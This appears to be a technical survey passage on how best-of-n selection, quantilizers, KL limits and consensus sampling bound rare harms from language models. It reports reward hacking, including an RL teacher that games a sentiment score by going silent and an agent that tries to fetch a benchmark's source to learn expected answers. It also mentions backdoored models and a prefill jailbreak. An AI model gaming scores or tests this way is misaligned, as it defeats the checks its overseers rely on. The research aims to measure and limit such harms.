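| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column also shows how often a hostile selector could return a harmful answer to these questions under best-of-10,000. All five models had been fine-tuned for safety, so a model that refuses nearly every harmful request in an ordinary test can still be a poor base for heavy selection. The judge's mistakes may inflate the figures, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers 63% of the time.

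Importance sampling can estimate such risks with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sample from this version, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version is 10,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful response, that response counts as 1/10,000 of a harmful sample. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate a risk of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Harmless rewording of a question sometimes changed its risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is weak evidence of the risk for a paraphrase.

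An estimate of this kind can still miss harms that the unsafe version rarely produces. Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible responses for harmful branches and add up their probabilities, which gives a guaranteed lower limit on the risk. This can prove that a base distribution is unsafe, but the cost bound requires an upper limit on the risk.

Other methods also target events too rare for ordinary sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling over inputs with extrapolation from a small model's internal values, and importance sampling did better. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model but repeatedly shifts effort to partial responses that seem to be heading toward the rare event. *Estimating Rare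 Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones and multiplies their conditional probabilities. A one-in-a-million event, for example, might become six steps that each have a one-in-ten probability.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates risk across many prompts by measuring how likely each test query is to elicit a bad behaviour, then extrapolating from the ten highest values. It uses samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A tenfold error is as large as the greatest increase in risk that best-of-10 can cause.

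### Why an imitator allows what its demonstrator never does

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model that imitates humans well may be unsafe even if the humans behind its training data are entirely safe. Training penalizes an imitator heavily for giving a low probability to something the human does, but only slightly for giving some probability to something the human never does. If the human never presses a button and the imitator presses it 1% of the time, the KL divergence of the human from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the human, who never presses the button.

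Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator chooses actions. Each hypothesis is a program, and a program L bits long starts with weight 2^−L. The imitator then updates the weights according to how well each program predicts the demonstrator's actions, and its own prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

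For any hypothesis h, we can build another, h′, that copies h until some event E first happens and then pursues a near-maximal reward. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before then can separate them. If h′ needs Δ more bits than h, it keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of h. The same construction works for every h, so the reward-seeking hypotheses together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight when E happens.

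The imitator therefore gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times its probability under the reward-seeking policy. A policy that starts seeking reward at E has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most

Δ ln 2 nats,

or about 14 nats for Δ = 20, however long it continues. The number Δ is a fixed constant plus the lengths of the shortest programs that specify the reward, the event, and a number that sets the target reward. For a simple reward and a simple event, Δ can be small. The event does not have to be important, only new. The arrival of a particular date would do.

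More training data hardly helps, because it only means that some of the simple events have already happened and does not reduce the share for those that have not. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A KL limit therefore has to stay fairly tight however good the imitator becomes. Limiting total variation distance instead works even worse, because only reward-maximizing actions then gain probability, even if the base is the trusted human.

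The theorem is alarming only if getting near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward signal. The theorem also concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without fine-tuning. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent that writes the teacher's side of a 256-token conversation while Mixtral writes the student's. After each student reply, the agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment model rates the reply. The agent's design caps its total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

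With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then did the same, and the sentiment model scored its empty replies as neutral (0.5). The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. Both changes used up divergence at the start and added little afterwards, like the switch to reward-seeking in the theorem. With 10 nats, the agent used almost its whole budget on moving toward empty messages and succeeded only part of the time.

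GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the teacher that had moved less from Mixtral:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

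In 512-token conversations with the same total budgets, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as in shorter conversations, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often, although the divergence per token was lower. A small divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that a model has stayed close to its base.

The paper argues that silence comes from Mixtral's imperfect imitation, since a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence is unlikely to appear in even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations. That estimate is a guess about the training data. The 22,000 figure also applies only if the fine-tuned model shows the behaviour in every conversation. If the behaviour appears in half of them, a 10-nat budget would allow a base probability as low as one in two billion.

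The experiment showed that a base model assigns some probability to simple, inhuman behaviour and that training can find and amplify it. It did not test the claim that optimality is what makes near-optimal policies simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. The result was a rude teacher, and the paper says current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

### Does the argument reach best-of-n?

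The theorem's proof bounds a probability ratio, so it also has a consequence for best-of-n. No sequence of actions is more than 2^Δ times as likely under the reward-seeking policy as under the imitator. If Δ = 20, capping this ratio at about a million would still allow a policy to seek reward all the time.

If one in 22,000 of Mixtral's conversations has a silent teacher, choosing the best of ten whole conversations produces a silent teacher at most once in 2,200 times, whereas a KL budget of 10 nats would allow one every time. Moderate selection among complete responses therefore avoids most of this amplification.

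Quantilizing a language model does not avoid the model's own errors in imitating humans, because the cap on each action's probability is relative to the model. If the model sometimes does something humans never do, a tenfold cap still lets the quantilizer do it up to ten times as often as the model. Selecting at every step is riskier because the caps multiply.

### An imitator that asks for help

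Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy, the pessimistic imitator, from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It keeps the hypotheses that remain reasonably probable and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human what to do.

Suppose two hypotheses about a trader remain. Under one, the trader places sham orders with probability 0.02, buys bonds with probability 0.58 and buys an index fund with probability 0.40. Under the other, these probabilities are 0, 0.50 and 0.50. The pessimistic imitator never places sham orders, buys bonds with probability 0.50 and the index fund with probability 0.40, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.10.

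If the true description of the human demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The designer can make the true description as likely as desired to be in the set by setting a low enough threshold for keeping hypotheses. Any limit on a policy's KL divergence from the imitator then also holds for its KL divergence from the demonstrator. Likewise, if a policy makes no action more than c times as likely as the imitator does, it makes none more than c times as likely as the demonstrator does, so the cost bound applies to the demonstrator's risk.

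Requests for help become rare in the long run, because the sum over time of the cube of their probability is finite. But nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and how to approximate it is an open question. An ensemble of models might be a start, though the paper expresses reservations about using one where mistakes could be catastrophic, since it might leave out the hypothesis that matters. The method also loses some capability because it rules out actions that humans might never take, however good they are.

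### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start from several models instead of several hypotheses. They assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm uses no score or ranking of quality:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a response y from it.
2. Compute the probability of y under all k models. Let a(y) be the average of the s lowest probabilities and b(y) the average of all k.
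3. Return y with probability a(y)/b(y). Otherwise try again, and give no answer after R failed rounds.

Suppose k = 3 and s = 2, and a compromised model writes a particular harmful response 30% of the time, while the two safe models write it with probabilities of one and three in a million. The response comes up in about 10% of rounds, and the algorithm accepts it about once in every 50,000 times it comes up. The algorithm therefore returns the response in about two rounds in a million, which is the average of the two safe models' probabilities.

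The general proof is equally short. A round draws y with probability b(y) and accepts it with probability a(y)/b(y), so it returns y with probability a(y). The s lowest probabilities cannot average more than those of the s safest models. Adding over all harmful responses and at most R rounds gives

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

This is the cost bound with R in place of n and the average of the safe models as the base distribution. It needs no definition of harm and also covers harm that no inspection could find, such as a secret message hidden in an image. But for undetectable harms, the guarantee depends entirely on the assumption that s models are safe, and clean samples cannot confirm that assumption.

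The method makes answers safer but does not improve their quality. A developer who also wants quality could run the algorithm n times and have a selector choose one answer, which raises the factor to at most nR.

The idea comes from work on copyright by Vyas and colleagues (2023). They train separate models on separate parts of the data and sample only where the models agree, so a work in one part has little influence on the output. Kalai and colleagues call that algorithm analogous to their own with s = 1. The guarantee of the Vyas algorithm can also be stated as a limit on the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, the quantity that a quantilizer caps.

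#### Overlap and abstention

The algorithm gives no answer in R rounds with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the sum of a(y) over all responses. Z depends on how much the models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all responses, of the lower of the two probabilities they assign. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1. The chance of no answer after ten rounds is then at most 35%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 44 rounds, which gives a risk factor of 44. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method has a better trade-off between this kind of risk guarantee and abstention.

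The overlap between two models shrinks quickly as responses get longer. Suppose two models differ only in how they choose between synonyms, with one using the first of two words 60% of the time and the other 40%. They overlap by 80% on a single choice, about 4% over 100 independent choices, and less than one in a billion over 1,000. Consensus sampling is therefore better suited to short, constrained answers than to essays, unless developers build models to overlap.

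The paper's image experiment avoids this problem. For 30 prompts, two sources were the same unmodified image model, and the third used that model to hide a fictitious card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never did. It gave no answer for 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. These rates are consistent with the formula's 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% for identical safe sources. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could be as high as 12%.

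Agreement also fails when models share a flaw. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), unanimous answers from four models of different families were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Kalai and colleagues likewise expect their method to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreak prompts, which often work on many models.

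#### Removing abstention

A December 2025 follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, changes the algorithm so that it always answers. After R failed rounds, it takes the rejected responses that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the largest total probability under the models that assign it the highest probability. The experiments used simulated unsafe models and counted how many answers came from each kind of model. The shares given below for unsafe models are the remainder after subtracting the other two outcomes.

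| Unsafe models | Original: safe model's answer | Original: no answer | Original: unsafe model's answer | New: safe model's answer | New: unsafe model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Colluding | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The new version is much more useful, and a larger share of its answers come from safe models. But for the same number of questions, it also gives more answers from unsafe models, about twice as many in the first and last rows. Its risk bound has an extra term, the probability that all R rounds fail times the chance that the forced answer is unsafe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats this term as negligible because the probability that all R rounds fail shrinks exponentially with R. In the paper's experiments, however, the original algorithm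 abstained more than 70% of the time, so forced answers made up most of the new version's output.

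## What happens when the score is wrong

Even with a safe base distribution, the quality of the selected responses depends on the score, and every learned score has errors. Taylor's argument covers scores that leave out harm. Scores also leave out benefits, and Carey worked out which guarantees still hold in that case.

### Hidden losses and hidden benefits

In what Carey calls a robust reward problem, an action's true value is the score U(a) plus a part the agent cannot see. This hidden part is the negative of the hidden cost, so a positive value means a benefit. The designers know that it averages at least −k over the base distribution, which in Carey's account comes from human demonstrations. The reasoning is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will still show it in the demonstrations. The agent should choose the policy with the highest expected true value in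 the worst case that fits what the designers know.

The best choice depends on how large the hidden losses and benefits can be. The table gives the floors for the trading program, in thousands of dollars, when k is 2.5.

| What the designers know about the hidden part | Imitation | 0.2-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is never positive | 4 | 9.5 | −150 |
| It is never below −50 | 4 | −28 | 50 |
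| Only its average | 4 | no floor | no floor |

If there are no hidden benefits, we are back in Taylor's case and the quantilizer does best. Carey extends this result to hidden benefits of up to some known size b. The proof measures how far each action's hidden part falls short of b. This shortfall is never negative and averages at most k + b under the base distribution, so the cost bound limits it to (k + b)/q under the quantilizer. Therefore

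expected true value ≥ expected U − (k + b)/q + b.

No policy has a higher floor than a quantilizer with the best q, but the floor drops quickly as b, the largest hidden benefit a plan can have, rises. If b is 10, the 0.2-quantilizer's floor is 22 − 62.5 + 10 = −30.5, well below the 4 that imitation guarantees.

If hidden losses have a limit and hidden benefits do not, quantilizing is a poor choice. The 0.2-quantilizer never picks plans E to J, so hidden benefits on those six could keep the average at −2.5 while the four plans it does pick each carry the full loss of 50. It would then earn 22 − 50 = −28. The maximizer risks the same loss, but its plan has a profit of 100, so it would still earn at least 50. Carey proves that in this situation no policy has a higher floor than the better of imitation and maximizing.

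If losses and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only imitating the human demonstrators guarantees a minimum level of performance. Any other policy makes some action more likely than under the base distribution and another less likely. If the first action carries an enormous loss and the second carries a benefit that offsets it on average for the demonstrators, the policy still has a large expected loss.

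### Chat answers, code patches and agents

A chat answer's hidden benefits are plausibly limited. An answer can only be so much better than its score suggests, but it can be far worse, since bad medical advice can kill. Reward models often underrate good answers, though, so b is not zero. Suppose they underrate answers by at most two points and their errors average out under the base distribution. At q = 0.1, the floor is then 18 points below the expected score, which on most reward scales is too low to guarantee anything about ordinary quality.

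A developer who worries mainly about disasters can avoid this problem by counting only disasters as hidden cost. This cost is never negative, even when the score misses benefits, so the cost bound applies. The bound limits the harm from disasters but doesn't guarantee a minimum overall value.

Which case a code patch falls into depends on where it is used. If a programmer tries it in an isolated copy of the project and reviews it before release, a bad patch wastes a limited amount of time, so it is reasonable to pick the patch with the best test results. If the patch goes straight into a bank's payment system, a hidden flaw can do enormous damage, while a patch that passes every test is unlikely to be much better than it looks. This second situation is close to the case Taylor had in mind.

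An agent that runs a business for a year could do great good or great harm that nobody foresaw, and selection could make the good rarer. In that case, only imitation guarantees a lower bound on total value. The probability of a particular disaster can still be capped, provided that the factors by which selection can raise it do not multiply at each step.

### Carey's three tasks

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In each, the agent received a flawed score in place of the true goal.

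| Task | Recorded games | Score given to the agent | True goal | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball |

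The maximizers were reinforcement-learning agents. The imitators learned from all the recorded human games, and the quantilizers learned only from the highest-scoring ones. The method description lists q values from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results also include 0.1 and 0.01.

The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the maximizer on all three tasks, but they rarely beat imitation. On Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did much better than the imitator, but quantilizers with a larger q differed little from it. On Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is true for the maximizer baseline but not for the imitation baseline.

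This is nearly the opposite of what the theory suggests. Taylor's guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, the one task where the hidden part is never positive. Hopper has no guarantee, but people who leaned further forward also tended to do better, so the flawed score was informative. On Video Pinball, a smaller q did not clearly raise even the game score, which suggests that the models failed to learn what made the best games good; the top 1% of 380 games is only about four. The experiments therefore show that maximizing a flawed score can go badly wrong, but they are a weak test of Taylor's guarantee.

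### Why quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the same problem in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one fixed reward model in place of human judges and optimized language models against other reward models that only approximated it. As the KL divergence from the original language model grew, the fixed reward model's score, which served as the true reward, first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence and then fell.

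Reinforcement learning used more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the true reward and to over-optimize. But at the same proxy score, the two methods had similar true rewards. A KL penalty raised the proxy score available at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the true reward. Larger language models gained less from optimization and over-optimized by about the same amount. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that this work left open how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, and that later research found a similar rise and fall in training without a separate reward model.

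Suppose half of a model's responses are wrong and score 1, 49.9% are correct and score 2, and the remaining 0.1% are wrong but score 3 because of an error in the reward model. Best-of-n then returns a correct response with probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ, which rises at first but falls toward zero as n grows.

| n | Correct | Wrong response that fools the reward model | Limit from the cost bound |
|---|---|---|---|
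| 1 | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 100% |

Extra draws mainly help to find a correct response until about the ninth, after which they mainly help to find a misleading one that the reward model scores too highly. The cost bound holds in every row, even where accuracy is falling, because it only limits misleading responses to becoming at most n times as common. A 0.1-quantilizer would be right 99% of the time, however many responses the developer drew to locate the cutoff.

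Real scores vary continuously, but the result still depends on whether correct or incorrect responses get the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compares the upper tails of the two groups' scores and derives four possible patterns as n grows, including steady improvement and reward hacking, another name for over-optimization. If scores are normally distributed and those of incorrect responses vary more, best-of-n eventually selects incorrect responses, even if correct ones score higher on average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) also derives conditions under which performance inevitably declines.

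Khalaf and colleagues propose two ways to soften the selection. HedgeTune searches for the best selection strength, and Best-of-Poisson uses a Poisson distribution to choose how many responses to draw. When rewards are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson comes very close to the ideal policy of KL-regularized fine-tuning. Its cap equals the average number of draws.

### Large samples and weak reward models

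Huang and colleagues describe the same trade-off with a bound that has two main terms. As n grows, the loss from failing to draw a good enough response shrinks roughly as 1/n, while the possible loss from errors in the score increases. Let ε² be the score's mean squared error over base responses. If squared error is the hidden cost, the cost bound limits the mean squared error over best-of-n's outputs to nε², so the average error is at most √n × ε. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error can reach 0.1 at n = 100 and 1, the full range of the scale, at n = 10,000.

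Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses to each problem and sampled from these to simulate best-of-8,192. They also tested their own method, a pessimistic form of rejection sampling. The table shows the relative change in accuracy from the base model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-8,192 | Phi-3-Mini, pessimistic | Mistral-7B, best-of-8,192 | Mistral-7B, pessimistic |
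|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ARMO-RM (8 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the weakest reward model, choosing from 8,192 responses was worse than taking one at random. With the two strongest, choosing from 8,192 still brought large gains, and pessimism usually made little difference or reduced the gains. The results for pessimism use the best value of its tuning parameter, which favours it. A gain at 8,192 responses doesn't rule out a larger gain at a smaller n.

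The pessimistic method aims for a policy whose probability ratio is zero below a threshold score λ and rises in a straight line above it:

P(y)/γ(y) = max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β).

For scores between 0 and 1, this ratio never exceeds 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1 the cap is 11, compared with about 22,000 for the ideal KL-regularized policy. The pessimistic policy therefore resembles a quantilizer, except that above the cutoff its ratio rises with the score instead of staying constant, and the cost bound applies to it. Huang and colleagues chose this policy to protect average quality, but it also protects against rare harms.

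### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) keep the selection rule but lower the scores of unusual responses, a method they call caution. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network predicts badly when a response is unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the score.

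The tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the OASST reward model and up to 512 responses per problem. The network was trained only on responses to GSM8K problems, so the other two tests show how well it transfers. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
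| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution reduced the decline on every test. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response would have worked better. Part of the effect may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model's top-ranked response out of 1,000 had the wrong answer and ignored the required format, and caution moved it to 996th place.

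The cap of n still applies, but any further safety benefit depends on whether harmful responses look unfamiliar to the network. A program with a subtle security hole may look like any other program, in which case the network would not penalize it.

### Adjusting to the spread of scores

Pessimism can pass over good responses when the reward model is accurate. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) tries to choose how much pessimism to use for each prompt. It scales scores from 0 to 1 and models the probability that a response scores within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). It calls the tail light when κ is small and heavy when κ is large. One response in 10,000 scores within 0.1 of the maximum at κ = 0.25, compared with 56% at κ = 4. "Heavy-tailed" therefore has a different meaning here than in the theorems of Kwa and colleagues, where scores have no upper limit.

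When high scores are rare, Hsu and colleagues recommend weighting responses exponentially by score, as soft best-of-n does, because a gentler rule would rarely pick the best ones. When high scores are common, they recommend weights that rise linearly with score, because strong selection gains little and exposes the choice to errors. Their method estimates κ from the highest scores in the sample and moves smoothly between the two rules.

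The experiments tested three language models with four reward models and up to 1,024 responses per prompt, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Ordinary best-of-n typically improved at first and then declined, while the pessimistic method levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher true reward than the pessimistic method and avoided the decline. It needs a reasonably large sample, because its estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 responses.

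The theory behind the method compares upper bounds on the loss, so it doesn't prove that one rule beats the other on a given prompt. The distribution of scores also doesn't show whether the top-scoring responses are correct, because two reward models can produce the same distribution for a prompt even if one scores correct answers highest and the other scores wrong answers highest.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) uses a small sample of responses with known true rewards to choose how much weight to give each of several models when scoring responses. The weight can be negative, so a reward model that consistently scores wrong answers above right ones can still be useful.

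### Filters that let harm through

Developers often add a safety filter, which removes responses it classifies as unsafe before the reward model picks the best of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how the filter's errors can combine with the reward model's. The filter lets a few unsafe responses through, and the reward model may rank these above the safe ones. Suppose 1% of draws are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response. Best-of-100 then returns an unsafe response 63% of the time, and best-of-500 does so 99% of the time.

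Best-of-n can select unsafe responses even when a very accurate filter screens them first. Wachi and colleagues prove that if scores have a heavier upper tail among the unsafe responses that pass the filter than among the safe ones, the chance of returning an unsafe response approaches certainty as n grows, however rare such responses are. In a simulation, 39% of responses were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The reward model's errors were five times as large on the unsafe responses that passed as on the safe ones. The share of unsafe outputs rose from 2.3% at n = 1 to 99.96% at n = 8,192.

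Picking at random among the responses that passed kept the share of unsafe responses close to its starting level. This method is rejection sampling with a pass rate of 0.4, so it makes an unsafe response at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely as it was before filtering, however large n is.

The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 harmful prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and used a separate classifier to judge which were actually unsafe. With the Beaver reward model, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 9.1% at n = 1 to 13.4% at n = 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%. The responses and the filter were the same, so the difference came from how the two reward models ranked the responses.

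At n = 256, both reward models returned an unsafe response about 1.6% of the time because no safe response had passed the filter. Every other unsafe response they returned had outscored all the safe ones, which happened 11.7% of the time with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

Wachi and colleagues also limit the damage with a pessimistic rule like that of Huang and colleagues. Let κ now be the unsafe share of the responses that pass the filter, and let C be the average probability ratio under the selected policy, measured against those responses. Then the unsafe share after selection is at most

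κ + √((C − 1) κ (1 − κ)).

This limit does not depend on n, but it is weak for rare harms because it contains the square root of κ. If κ is one in a million and C is 10, it allows an unsafe share of 0.3%. A cap of 10 on the largest ratio would allow only one in 100,000, which is 300 times lower. The ideal version of the pessimistic rule has such a cap, so the stronger bound applies to it too. Neither bound rules out unsafe responses that pass the filter. With Skywork, the pessimistic rule returned more of them than plain best-of-256 (8.7% against 6.8%).

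### How little this reveals about rare harm

Selection with a good reward model can make a system safer. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an attack that writes the opening words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. Best-of-64 with a Skywork reward model lowered the attack's success rate from 54.0% to 34.3% and refusals of harmless questions from 6.0% to 0.4%.

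The following table compares the results for unsafe answers. No rate can exceed 100%, which limits the increase that each experiment could have detected. The last column gives this limit.

| Experiment | n | Unsafe before selection | Unsafe after selection | Factor | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachi and colleagues, Beaver | 256 | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.5 | 11 |
| Wachi and colleagues, Skywork | 256 | 9.1% | 6.8% | 0.7 | 11 |
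| Lin and Zhang | 64 | 54.0% | 34.3% | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The cost bound would have allowed harm to increase by factors of 256 and 64, and the harms in these experiments were too common for that to rule anything out. A large increase on a few prompts can also barely change the average over many. If a harmful answer went from one in 1,000 to one in ten on 1% of prompts, the overall rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points.

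Studies of agents have the opposite problem, with too few events to count. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that choose among several actions at each turn. A judge found reward hacking in 17 of 2,300 successful attempts, with no significant increase under best-of-n. No setting had more than three cases, so even a doubling could have gone unnoticed. In one case, the selector chose an action that tried to reach the benchmark's online repository, on the reasoning that the source code probably defined the expected answer. The count excludes failed attempts, which can also do damage.

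*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring physical harm. It counts how often a robot-control model breaks simulated or real-world constraints when choosing from up to 75 candidate actions.

As n grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high. At n = 75, soft best-of-n helped modestly, but no single temperature was best for both task completion and broken constraints under every type of scoring error.

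The silent-teacher experiment did start from a behaviour that the base model rarely shows, but that behaviour was merely rude.

### What a direct test would measure

A direct test requires a severe harm that is rare under the base distribution but common enough to measure. Suppose a model leaves a particular security hole in one program out of 10,000, and a reliable check can detect it. About 100 programs in a million would then have the hole. Researchers could randomly divide the million programs into 100,000 groups of ten and let the selector choose one from each group.

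The result depends on how many of the 100 flawed programs win their groups. If ten win, flawed programs are as common after selection as before. If 50 win, they are five times as common, and if all 100 win, they are ten times as common, which is the cap. No outcome could exceed the cap, so the test would measure how much of the permitted increase a real reward model causes.

The check would have to be very accurate. If it wrongly flagged one sound program in 10,000, about half of the flagged programs would be sound. Researchers should also repeat the test with a reward model trained to reward programs that use the hole, since an ordinary one may neither reward nor penalise them.

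The outcome is uncertain for fine-tuned models because no proof caps their probability ratios. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of the same model, one on raw scores and one on percentiles, until each matched the average score of best-of-10, then draw a million programs from each. Best-of-10 can produce the hole in at most one program in 1,000. If the copy trained on raw scores produced it in one program in 50, while the copy trained on percentiles stayed near one in 1,000, that would be direct evidence that capping the ratio prevents harm in practice.
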